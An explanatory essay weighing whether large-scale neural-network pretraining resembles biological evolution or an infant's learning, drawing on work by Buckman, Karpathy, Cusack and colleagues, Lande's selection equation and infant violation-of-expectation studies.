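# Is large-scale pretraining more like evolution or like a child's learning?

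## What is being compared: pretraining, evolution and infant learning

Neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots and image generators, acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a network learns to predict missing or upcoming parts of a very large body of text, images or video. Researchers often compare pretraining to a biological process, but they disagree about which one. In the evolution reading, pretraining corresponds to natural selection, and the pretrained network corresponds to a newborn. In the childhood reading, pretraining corresponds to what one individual learns after birth, and the untrained network corresponds to a newborn. An intermediate reading holds that pretraining does some of what both processes do but matches neither.

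The difference matters when somebody compares a model with a baby. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) trained a video model called V-JEPA on about a week of footage. The model then scored well above chance on a kind of test that psychologists devised for infants. If this training is like a child's learning, the model learned from watching what a baby might also learn that way. If it is like evolution, the footage stands in for the history of a species, and the result is little evidence of how much a baby has to learn for itself.

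### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes on a result. These strengths are the network's weights, and large models have billions of them. Engineers decide in advance how many units there are, how they connect and which operations they perform. This architecture can be described in kilobytes of code, according to *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, an online essay on the differences between models and people. The weights start at random values, and the network can do nothing useful until it is trained. Garrido's group found that untrained copies of V-JEPA performed close to chance.

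Gradient descent turns the random network into a capable one. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, illustrates the task of a language model with a sentence that breaks off: "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the error, or loss, L, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to this token. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The program then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight the other way:

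w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole body of text, and the average loss falls. Researchers call the method self-supervised because the right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. V-JEPA is trained on video in much the same way. The program blanks out part of a clip, and the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part, not its pixels. The network itself learns how to compute these descriptions.

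Fine-tuning follows pretraining. It is a shorter round of training on a narrower task or on examples of the behaviour the developers want, and it usually changes the same weights by the same procedure. Some developers also use reinforcement learning at this stage, adjusting the network according to rewards for what it does. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and people start to use the model.

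A model with frozen weights can still adapt to its input. If a user types several pairs of numbers that all lie on one straight line, then the first half of a new pair, a suitably trained network will complete the pair correctly, even though the line is new to it and its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, discussed the example with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He likened the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the current input to working memory. A model asked about a book from memory gets it roughly right, and does much better with the chapter pasted into its input. The model loses what it learned from the input once that input is removed.

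### Genes, brains and individual learning

Biology also has a slow process and a fast one, with a step in between. Natural selection, the slow process, works on genes. Animals carry different gene variants, and the variants that help them leave more offspring become more common over generations. What an animal learns in its lifetime does not enter the genes it passes on.

Before genes can influence behaviour, development, the growth of a body from a fertilised egg, has to use them to build a brain. In some cases this brain comes with finished abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions turtles that head for the sea after hatching and mice that react to a looming shape. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that animals learn fast because their brains have so much structure at birth. But a genome is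 far too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it can only carry compressed instructions for building one. Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck".

The third step is learning in the ordinary sense. Experience strengthens and weakens synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and these changes are lost when the individual dies. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which develops Zador's idea into an algorithm, describes the whole process as two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop, an animal's learning as the inner one, and the genome carrying a limited amount of information between them.

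Ordinary network training has no such channel. Gradient descent directly adjusts the working circuit, and people use the circuit that training produces. Patel raised this point against Karpathy, arguing that a model's weights are already a brain, whereas a brain has to grow from a sperm and egg.

### What infants expect of objects

Four-month-olds cannot answer questions and are clumsy with their hands, and until about nine months infants do not reach around a screen for a toy they have just watched disappear behind it. Psychologists therefore measure where infants look and for how long. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two scenes that differ in only one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out the other side in one scene and never reappears in the other. If infants look longer when the ball vanishes, the experimenters conclude that they expected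 it to continue to exist. Infants may also look longer for other reasons, such as preferring one of the pictures, so experimenters usually let them get used to similar scenes first. Video models can be given the same kind of test, with prediction error in place of looking time. V-JEPA computes an abstract description of the frames so far and predicts the description of the next ones. A program then measures the distance between this prediction and the description of the actual frames, and the model passes if the error is larger for the impossible video. For both infants and models, the test measures expectations at the time of testing, and it works the same way whether those expectations were inherited or recently learned.

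Results from such tests are a main support for the core knowledge hypothesis, which O'Doherty (2026), in the Stanford lecture *Modelling Infant Development*, attributes to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that infants have innate or very early systems for representing a few basic subjects: objects, agents, number and space. Each system is specialised for its subject and evolutionarily old. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, begins the case for an object system with the age at which infants show these abilities. Between three and six months, infants represent an object as still there when it is completely hidden, and they can keep track of at least two hidden objects in one scene. The youngest do not yet reach for things or crawl around them, so they cannot have learned this by handling objects.

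Infants could still have learned by looking that a partly hidden object is whole, and the evidence in humans is less clear on this point. In one series of experiments, infants watched an object move back and forth while a block hid its middle. They then saw either a whole object or two pieces with a gap between them. Four-month-olds looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had perceived a whole object behind the block. Newborns looked longer at the whole object, which suggests that they had perceived two separate pieces. Two-month-olds showed no preference, but they too perceived a single object when the experimenters made the motion easier to see, so their difficulty may have been with vision rather than knowledge about objects. The question remained open for newborns. The evidence from chicks is clearer. Experimenters kept newly hatched chicks for two days in a cage that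 was empty except for a hanging triangle. When moved to a new chamber, the chicks stayed closer to a triangle with its middle hidden than to one with a piece missing. They had never seen one thing hide another, and Spelke concludes that this ability is innate in chicks.

In the old debate over how the mind starts out, nativists hold that it is rich and specialised for particular subjects, and empiricists that it is sparse and general-purpose. Philosophers have long disputed what "innate" means, but the rough sense of "present before the individual's own experience" is enough to compare the two readings.

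### Two columns of correspondences

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* states the evolution reading most plainly. It compares gradient descent to evolution, in-context learning to human learning, and the weights to DNA. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro likewise describe training language models as greatly accelerated evolution in an environment of pure text. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) gives a scientific version of the childhood reading. A foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the paper proposes that babies use their long helpless period to build something similar from what they see, hear and feel. Wang's *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology* (2020) takes a similar view, treating the training of the weights as nurture and the architecture,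 together with much of the initialisation, as nature.

The table shows how each reading interprets the stages of a model's history. Where a reading's proponents do not spell this out, the cell gives what the reading implies.

| Stage in the model's history | Evolution reading | Childhood reading |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of architecture | The conditions under which evolution starts | The plan of the brain, itself a product of evolution |
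| Random initialisation | A lineage before selection has shaped it | The newborn |
| Pretraining | Natural selection over many generations | Learning from the senses in infancy |
| Pretrained weights | The genome and the abilities it gives a newborn | The synapses of a child with some experience |
| Fine-tuning | Further selection under narrower demands | Learning particular skills, such as walking and talking |
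| Start of a session with a user | Birth | An ordinary moment in a life already under way |
| In-context learning | Learning within a lifetime | Holding new information in working memory |

Both columns have awkward entries. Buckman gives no counterpart for the architecture, which on his reading has to exist before evolution begins. In the childhood column, evolution corresponds to the engineers' design of the architecture, even though they chose it in a few years and described it in a few kilobytes.

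People often adopt one of the two readings without noticing. Western Sydney University's *Researchers trained an AI model to 'think' like a baby* contrasts AI models, which typically start from a blank slate, with infants, who start with some principled expectations about objects. This compares the newborn with the untrained network, as the childhood reading does. The evolution reading compares the newborn with the pretrained network, which is not a blank slate.

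### Where an analogy can hold or fail

Four respects in which the comparison can hold or fail recur in the arguments. One is the process of change. Gradient descent calculates a small correction for every weight, selection favours some whole organisms over others, and a child's synapses change by mechanisms that neuroscientists only partly understand. Wang deliberately sets this respect aside and accepts a similarity of function despite the different mechanisms.

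The processes can also be compared by what they store. Pretraining stores weights, which on the face of it resemble synapses more than genes. Weights and synapses are both the connection strengths of a working network, and Cusack and colleagues map one roughly onto the other, whereas a genome is a recipe for growing such a network.

The amount of data depends on what one counts, although it sounds like the simplest of the four to check. The smallest V-JEPA training set held 128 hours of distinct video, which the training program replayed until the model had processed the equivalent of thirty years. The first figure looks tiny compared with a child's experience, and the second looks enormous. It is not even obvious what the data are for evolution, since selection depends only on which animals survive and reproduce, and the animals perceived much more than that.

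The last point of comparison is how each process affects later learning. Evolution, pretraining and a child's first year all leave the learner with a prior, also called an inductive bias, which makes it favour some conclusions over others before it has seen the data in question. The fact that pretrained models pick up new tasks from few examples is therefore consistent with both the evolution and the child-learning readings, and cannot by itself decide between them.

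An analogy may hold in one of these respects and fail in another, so it should be judged by whether it holds in the respects that a given inference relies on. Karpathy, for example, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" when he explains how a model gets a starting point for further training, and compares the model's weights to a person's faded memory of a book when he explains why it helps to paste the chapter into the prompt. The two comparisons belong to different columns of the table, but they are consistent because he draws a different conclusion from each. Buckman uses evolution to explain why pretraining takes far more text than any person reads. He concedes that the analogy fits storage less well, since large language models already have more parameters than human DNA would suggest.

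It is sensible here to follow Wang's rule and judge each brain analogy in its own context, by whether it yields predictions that an experiment could refute or designs that engineers can benchmark. Pope applies similar scrutiny to a forecast in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Human abilities grew rapidly once people could learn and build far faster than evolution could change them, and some writers on AI risk expect a similar jump when training produces a fast learner inside a network. Pope replies that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution, which makes evolution a bad guide to how AI capabilities will grow during training. This objection concerns the process of change, so someone could accept it and still think that a pretrained network resembles a newborn in how well prepared it is to learn.

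## The case for treating pretraining as evolution

Buckman bases the comparison with evolution on several differences between training a network and human learning. A network is trained and then used, whereas people learn all the time. It needs several orders of magnitude more text than an articulate person ever sees. People pick up skills from an explanation or a handful of examples, but developers need a large data set to fine-tune a new skill into a network. Fine-tuning on one skill can also ruin a network's performance on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and people don't lose skills so suddenly.

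Some researchers take these differences as evidence that neural networks trained in this way cannot reach human intelligence. Buckman thinks they have been comparing training with the wrong process. In the evolution reading, the differences turn into similarities. His argument then rests on four premises:

1. Human intelligence has two phases, evolution and then learning, and a model has two as well, training and then use.
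2. The first phase takes a vast amount of data in both cases.
3. The first phase can destroy earlier abilities in both cases.
4. Fast learning from few examples happens only in the second phase, within a lifetime or within the model's input.

The first premise needs some qualification. A model's weights usually stop changing before people use it, but selection keeps acting on a species while each generation learns. Buckman gives no biological example for the third premise. One of his readers jokingly suggested that we catastrophically forgot how to breathe underwater after Tiktaalik, an early fish with limb-like fins, left the sea. Lineages do lose abilities they no longer need, but this takes many generations, while a network can lose abilities after a short round of fine-tuning. The fourth premise matters most because it concerns what the first phase is good for, but it also fits a child,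 whose early years make later learning faster.

A similar argument predates the current chatbots. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) responded to the complaint that image classifiers need thousands of labelled pictures, while a child can supposedly learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book. He argued that the child has a head start from evolution, which can be seen as a pretrained model, with natural selection as the supervisory signal over millions of years. Training a network from random weights may therefore resemble a simulation of evolution more than an adult's learning of a new concept. This comparison is with an adult, however, and Hernandez-Garcia also argues that machine-learning researchers underestimate how much data and guidance infants receive. That leaves open how much of pretraining corresponds to evolution and how much to childhood.

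### Starting from nothing

Karpathy (2025) turns to evolution in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post he wrote after listening to Patel's interview with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton takes animals as his model and wants a machine that learns from its own dealings with the world, without first imitating web pages. Karpathy replies that animals don't learn from scratch either. A zebra runs around the savannah and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement learner with random weights could not do this, because it would start by twitching its muscles at random. He concludes that DNA encodes a powerful initial state for the brain's billions of parameters. On his account, much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and the rest is comparable to fine-tuning.

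The "cold start problem" is engineers' term for the difficulty of learning with nothing to build on. Karpathy told Patel that he ran into it at OpenAI, in an early project on agents meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. These agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so they rarely earned a reward and had little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a pretrained language model, and they are far more competent. Karpathy writes that nobody is going to rerun evolution to get a starting point, but internet documents are plentiful, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

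The analogy is about function, in that both processes bring a learner to the point where trial and error becomes effective. Karpathy does not extend it to how the two processes work or what they produce. In the same post, he describes research on language models as "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By a ghost he means an imperfect replica of people, distilled statistically from the documents they have written. He thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, but they might also stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

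He therefore supports the evolution reading less than his phrase suggests. The cold start argument shows that pretraining fills a gap that evolution fills in zebras, but not that evolution fills the whole gap in humans. A zebra has to run almost as soon as it is born, while a human baby spends many months watching and listening before it can do much, and some of its preparation may happen then.

### Language models as Darwinian creatures

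The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, take the comparison more literally and apply it to a dispute in linguistics. Dutch speakers can shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in *dat is goed* ("that is good"), but not in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). No parent teaches this, yet children grasp it. Noam Chomsky inferred from such cases that children have an innate language faculty, Universal Grammar. Language models now follow many of these rules, and some researchers conclude that children need no innate grammar. The linguists reply that this doesn't follow if training is a kind of evolution. The model's success would then show that an evolutionary process can produce grammar, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether children learn language or develop it from an innate faculty.

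Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro class language models as Darwinian creatures, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for creatures whose behaviour is fixed by natural selection. They treat text as the environment, the demand for good predictions as the selection pressure, and each small change to the weights as a mutation. Dennett's other categories are Skinnerian creatures, which also learn from reward and punishment; Popperian creatures, which can try out an action in imagination first; and Gregorian creatures, which think with tools they take over from others, above all language.

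They define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection in a population over generations, and gradient descent meets little of this definition. Training usually changes a single network. The "population" in their account is all the settings its weights could take, almost none of which ever exist. The changes aren't blind either, because the training program calculates which direction reduces the error before it changes the weights. A trained model also doesn't fit the description of a Darwinian creature very well, since Darwinian creatures cannot adjust their behaviour to experience and a language model does so in context.

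Universal Grammar also has two counterparts in their account. They call the architecture a "digital genome" that limits what the network can acquire, as Universal Grammar does for a child. The endowment then exists before training, and training corresponds to learning a language, as in the childhood reading. But they also expect a trained model to contain something like Universal Grammar, which makes the endowment a product of training.

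This second idea predicts that a trained model will need little data to learn a human language that was missing from its training set, and will struggle with an artificial language that breaks the principles of Universal Grammar. This result would be interesting but would not settle which reading is right, because someone who had grown up with forty languages would presumably also find a forty-first easy and an unnatural one hard.

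Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also argue from the amount of training text. They say that reading the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2,855 years without stopping, and they call this close to an evolutionary timescale. They got the figure from ChatGPT. It equals about forty human lifetimes, which is much shorter than the tens to hundreds of thousands of years they say the human capacity for language took to evolve.

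### Selection as gradient ascent

Gradient descent could still have the same effect as selection without being selection. Buckman claims in a footnote that, under a handful of assumptions, evolution behaves like gradient descent in the limit, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Biologists have an equation for this, named after Russell Lande. It gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

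Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is a list of average traits, such as leg length and body weight, and W̄ is the population's mean fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring. The term ∇ ln W̄ is the selection gradient. As *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines it for a single trait, it is the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the average trait, so it measures how steeply fitness rises as the average shifts. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the genetic variance of each trait, and the other entries record how far the traits vary together. Gradient descent, written the same way, changes a network's weights w by

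Δw = −η ∇L(w)

where L is the loss and η the step size.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives Lande's equation from the more general Price equation. The derivation is simple for a single trait z. Let r be an animal's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the population average. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the next generation's mean is the parents' mean with each parent weighted by r. The change in the mean is then E(rz) − E(z), where E is the average over the parents. Since r averages 1, this is the covariance of r and z. If r rises roughly linearly with z across the population, with slope β, the covariance is β times the variance of z. When fitness differences are small, the slope of relative fitness is also the slope of log fitness, so the result has the form of Lande's equation, which includes only the heritable part of the variance.

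Suppose leg length in a herd has a genetic variance of 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises fitness by 2 per cent. Average leg length then increases by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 centimetres in a generation. If all the animals were genetically identical, the variance would be zero and the average would not change, however useful longer legs might be.

Both equations multiply a slope by a term that sets the step size. Their signs differ only because selection climbs towards higher fitness while gradient descent moves down towards lower error. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" and treats a population's variance as its learning rate. However, G also lets selection on one trait change another. If long-legged animals tend to be heavy for genetic reasons, selection for longer legs makes the herd heavier too, whereas plain gradient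 descent uses the same η for every weight in the model.

Evolution and pretraining both modify what already exists in small steps, without looking ahead, so both can leave useless remnants behind. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, gives the example of units in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. The network performs better when researchers prevent these units from forming during training, even though the units look essential. Saphra compares them to vestigial features in animals and recommends studying a network's history as biologists study a species' history.

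In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed neural networks trained by random mutation of their weights, with a rule for which mutations to keep. They proved that for very small mutations this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, which averages out over many independent runs. In simulations the match also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. Grimmer objects that their rule for accepting mutations comes from physics and has no basis in population genetics, and offers a derivation from evolutionary principles instead. It shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving population if a particular kind of noise is added. The derivation requires the population to reproduce asexually, and it covers Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent,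 only if one of Adam's terms is changed.

Lande's equation has conditions too. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* says that it assumes a very large population and traits that depend on many genes of small effect. The paper adds that predicted changes often fail to appear in nature or go the opposite way, because the traits are correlated with others that nobody measured. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, points out that the closely related breeder's equation relies strongly on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe.

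Even where all the conditions hold, the shared form supports the evolution reading less than it seems to. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that one formula covers both natural selection and gradient descent:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually a slope, M rescales it, b covers extras such as momentum, and ξ is noise. But the same formula covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence, which cognitive scientists often use to model how individuals learn. Frank says explicitly that the formula is a mathematical structure, not an empirical claim. If it fits a species and an individual equally well, we can't use its fit to pretraining to decide which of them pretraining resembles.

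### How much each trial teaches

The slope comes from very different sources in the two processes, which the equations don't show. In natural selection, as Frank explains, the slope is a statistical trend across a population, such as animals with longer legs leaving more offspring on average. Gradient descent instead uses an exact derivative at a single point, the network's current weights.

A foal's death in its first week is a single outcome for the whole animal. It doesn't show whether the problem was in the legs, the eyes or the immune system, or whether a lion killed a healthy foal. Separating these causes requires comparing many animals. A single wrong prediction by a network, by contrast, yields a separate correction for every weight. The training program computes these corrections by working backwards from the error (backpropagation). Estimating them by changing one weight at a time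 would take a billion extra trials for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation finds them all with a small multiple of the computation needed for one prediction, and it does so for every example.

Buckman acknowledges this and treats it as a matter of efficiency, since backpropagation computes the same update with far less work. That is a fair answer for some purposes, but the difference in efficiency weakens his second premise. Evolution is slow partly because each life yields so little information about which genes to favour. Pretraining gets a detailed correction from every word and still needs an enormous amount of text, so the two first phases must be long for partly different reasons.

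On this measure, reinforcement learning looks more like selection than pretraining does. In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy describes a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem. The training program checks only the final answers, then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He compares this to sucking supervision through a straw, because one check at the end supplies the feedback for every step. Natural selection similarly acts on whole animals, so harmful genes can spread because they sit beside useful ones. The evolution reading compares pretraining to selection, but the reinforcement learning that developers normally use afterwards resembles selection more in this respect.

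### What dies with the individual

Pope, who rejects evolution as a guide to AI progress, also objects that developers don't train AI the way evolution works. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates over a twenty-year generation, and in most species only a slight shift in the mix of genes outlasts them. To train AI this way, developers would have to start a learner from scratch, let it learn for a billion steps, delete it, make one small adjustment to the starting design and begin again. Instead, they train one large model and keep it. The closest thing in AI to an outer loop over many learners is engineers' tuning of architectures and training settings, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4 took as much computation as its final training run.

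On this view, pretraining resembles a single long lifetime whose lessons are kept. A defender of the evolution reading could reply that pretraining also discards some learning. While a network processes a training passage, it also adapts to the passage in context, and this adaptation is lost when the passage ends. Only a tiny change in the weights remains, much as only a tiny change in gene frequencies remains after a generation.

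Pretraining and evolution are similar in structure, but they differ in what information they retain. If a training passage contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the update makes the network more likely to complete that sentence correctly next time, so the content of the text enters the weights directly. A zebra that finds a new waterhole may live longer and leave more foals, but the location of the waterhole never enters its genes.

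### Knowledge that nobody is born with

As a result, a pretrained model has knowledge that a newborn lacks, such as English and the capital of France. In the interview, Patel used this difference to challenge Karpathy's comparison. He argued that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. He allowed that the analogy might still hold if pretraining mainly produces something that is good at learning.

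Karpathy replied that pretraining does two unrelated things. The network picks up facts, and it also develops internal procedures for tasks such as in-context learning. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". He thinks the knowledge can even get in the way. When he was writing an unusual program in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his own method of synchronising several processors with the standard one, which was common in their training data.

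If a model's procedures can be separated from its facts, acquiring the procedures could be compared to evolution and acquiring the facts to a child's learning. But Karpathy was proposing this separation as a line of research, and in existing models the same gradient steps on the same text produce both. Buckman concedes a related point, that a model at the start of a session is much further along than a baby at birth.

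Selection needs many generations to build something in, so evolution can only store what remains useful for that long, which rules out facts about France. Every generation of zebras benefits from following their mothers, and solid things have been solid throughout the history of life. The names of capitals and the words of a language change too quickly. Pretraining has no such limit and stores whatever helps prediction, however recent. The objection is therefore strong against treating a whole language model as a newborn, but weaker when the comparison is confined to knowledge that evolution could have built in, such as how physical objects behave.

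### Records made by people

Karpathy calls language models ghosts mainly because they learn by imitating what people have written. The text supplies the correct output at every step, and he thinks almost nothing like this happens to animals. They watch others, but nobody steers their movements. The closest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon, and he is unsure whether the child's brain learns from the movement in that way.

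Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro would answer that text is the environment in which language models evolved. They accept the consequences, including that such a model lacks any direct experience of the physical world, just as a fish that evolved in water cannot breathe air. But text is an odd environment because the people who wrote it already had the abilities in question. A network can therefore reproduce solutions that our ancestors had to find without examples to copy. Buckman's statement that evolution compresses ancestral sensory experience into DNA obscures this difference. Genes reflect which ancestors survived and reproduced, but they don't record what those ancestors saw or said.

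Humans pass on knowledge of that kind through culture, the one large exception to Pope's account of discarded learning. Culture lets each generation hand on part of what it has learned, which Pope describes in machine-learning terms as better training data for the next generation. He estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Written text is a large part of this inheritance, and people learn from it individually, after birth. A language model trained on text does something children also do, though on a far larger scale and without a body or a teacher.

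The objection is weaker against video models. People chose what to film and edited some of the footage, but they didn't decide how a dropped cup falls. Such footage could stand in for either what a species has experienced over millions of years or what a baby sees from its high chair.

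## The case for treating pretraining as a child's learning

The childhood view compares a network in pretraining to a baby, which takes in a lot during its first year but can do very little. Cusack and colleagues base their version on the puzzle of why human infants' long helpless period has survived throughout evolution, even though it puts babies at risk and burdens their parents. Horses and chickens can walk on the day they are born, while humans typically take seven months to roll over and about a year to walk.

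In Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models* (2024), Cusack and colleagues propose that babies spend their helpless months on something like pretraining, which makes their later learning faster. Since the 1960s, according to the article, scientists have explained this helplessness by the constraints of birth. On this account, upright walking limits the width of the pelvis and babies have big heads, so they have to be born while their brains are still immature. Another theory is that a mother can supply only limited energy to a fetus. Both explanations assume an immature brain, an assumption that Cusack and colleagues reject.

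### How mature a newborn's brain is

Their evidence from other species comes from Translating Time, a project that matches ages across mammals. Its model covers 271 events in brain development in 18 species, such as the production of nerve cells and the growth of axons, the long fibres that connect them. These events follow much the same order in every species, so each one gets a single position s on a common scale. A straight line then relates this position to the logarithm of an animal's age since conception:

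ln(age in days) = a + b·s

The values of a and b differ between species. The slope b is 3.72 for humans and 2.91 for sheep, so a step of 0.1 along the scale multiplies a human's age by about 1.45 and a sheep's by about 1.34. Across species, the model's predicted ages correlate with the measured ages at r = 0.993, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Species are born at different points on this scale. Mice are born early, before many of their axons have grown, while sheep are born late and humans relatively late. By birth, most parts of a human brain have produced their nerve cells and extended their axons, although many synapses still have to form and many fibres still lack insulating myelin. The high correlation supports the common scale, but the conclusion that humans are not unusually immature at birth depends on where birth falls on it. Cusack and colleagues also accept that the human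 system for movement is immature at birth and that the brain grows a great deal in the first two years. Their evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that babies are too immature to learn than against the idea that they are too immature to walk.

Brain scans can cover systems that a comparison with mice cannot, such as those for language. Newborns' fibre connections are already laid out much like an adult's. Regions whose activity rises and falls together in adults do so in newborns too, including some that adults use to control their attention and actions. In preterm babies, a touch on different limbs activates different parts of the cortex. By three months, learning a sequence of pictures changes activity in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.

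O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, scanned 112 awake two-month-olds, 101 of whom gave usable data, while the infants watched pictures from 12 categories. They measured how similar the brain activity was for each pair of pictures, then compared the infants' pattern of similarities with that of 17 adults. The two patterns correlated at 0.79 in early visual cortex and 0.58 in the ventral visual cortex, which helps adults recognise objects. In a summary of the team's later study, Nature Asia (2026) reports that the infants' visual areas separated animate from inanimate things much as adults' do. But The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports that a region on the side of the brain that supports the perception of shape showed no sign of categories at two months.

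These results make it hard to argue that infants' brains are too immature to learn from what they see, but they don't show where the categories came from. The infants had already been looking at things for two months, and Nature Asia describes the balance between experience and what is present at birth as an open question. If most of this organisation is present at birth, a newborn will look less like an untrained network, and evidence that Cusack and colleagues use to support the childhood reading would favour the evolution reading instead.

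### Learning before acting

Cusack and colleagues argue, partly by elimination, that infants learn through something like pretraining. Engineers can train a network with labels, with rewards for its actions, or by self-supervision. Infants know very few words until about eight months, so labels can't teach them much before then. Their movements are too limited for much trial and error with walking or grasping. They do receive rich sensory input, starting with sounds in the womb, and a learner can find patterns in it without labels or rewards.

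The argument that such a phase is worthwhile comes from machine learning, where large networks gain more from pretraining than small ones. A large network can solve a narrow task in many ways, and if it is trained on that task alone, it often learns accidental features of the examples that don't carry over to new ones. Broad pretraining reduces this risk. The infant brain has more synapses than the largest models compared had weights, so by the same logic it should gain a lot.

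A period of inactivity can improve later performance even on motor skills. When engineers train a simulated body by reward to walk, it has to learn from scratch to do something else. If the network first watches without acting and only later practises for rewards, it adapts to many tasks more easily.

The authors derive a two-stage theory from this. In the first stage, during the helpless months, the brain learns to represent what it perceives, but these representations are not yet connected to outputs, so the infant can't use them to name things or choose actions. In the second, the infant builds on these representations by learning from labels and rewards. The theory predicts that more brain systems become involved after the helpless period, such as parts of the frontal lobes that select actions. Researchers could test this by scanning the same children repeatedly and comparing their brains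 with networks at each stage of training.

This prediction separates the theory from an earlier one by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. She compared childhood to simulated annealing, a method that searches for a good solution by taking large random steps at first and smaller ones later. The early randomness helps the search avoid settling on a mediocre solution. Early aimlessness is useful in both theories, but Gopnik's does not predict that the kind of learning changes when the helpless period ends.

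The machine results show that a long phase of watching can help, but not that babies have one. Cusack and colleagues point out that macaques are a difficult case, because they are helpless for a shorter time and yet their visual representations look quite similar to ours. The researchers expect the benefit of a longer helpless period to appear in visual skills that only humans have. They also cite a finding that species with longer helpless periods are more intelligent as adults. But species with larger brains also take longer to develop, which could produce the same correlation without any pretraining. Walking on two legs may also delay human babies, and the researchers leave open how much of the helplessness is due to such motor limits.

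### Infants who act from the start

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu replied to the theory in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025). They accept that a newborn's brain is relatively mature and that infants learn from statistical patterns, but they reject the premise that this learning is at first disconnected from goals and actions.

Within weeks of birth, they write, infants learn from rewards and cry in ways that bring a caregiver. Between two and five months, they begin to make sounds to get a response from adults, and the responses help them learn the sounds of their language. Three-month-olds with experience of an action predict other people's actions differently. At three or four months, language starts to affect how infants form categories, well before the age at which Cusack and colleagues expect labels to matter.

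Zettersten and colleagues also question how helpless babies are. They argue that walking and fluent speech are adults' goals, and that newborns have abilities suited to their own needs. A newborn finds milk by turning its head towards a touch on the cheek, and attracts a caregiver by seeking eye contact. The researchers suggest that the long period of dependence evolved for learning from other people. Cusack and colleagues had already considered a similar theory and replied that social learning is only part of what infants do, since they can also learn much from objects.

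Children start to walk at ages that vary by months, depending partly on how their caregivers handle them. If a longer helpless phase gave children better representations, early walkers should do worse later. Zettersten and colleagues point out that earlier walking instead predicts earlier language. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a child who develops quickly in general may do both early, even if a longer helpless phase has benefits. A bigger problem for the theory is that infants make sounds to get replies, so they are already using what they have learned to act on the world.

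Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that infants learn actively and that this may shape self-supervised learning. The disagreement is therefore about how separate the two stages are. An infant's activity also doesn't show that every part of the brain helps produce it. Early in development, the brainstem produces movements before the cortex does, and the cortex receives the resulting sensations. A baby's motor cortex could therefore still be learning mostly from input even while the baby kicks.

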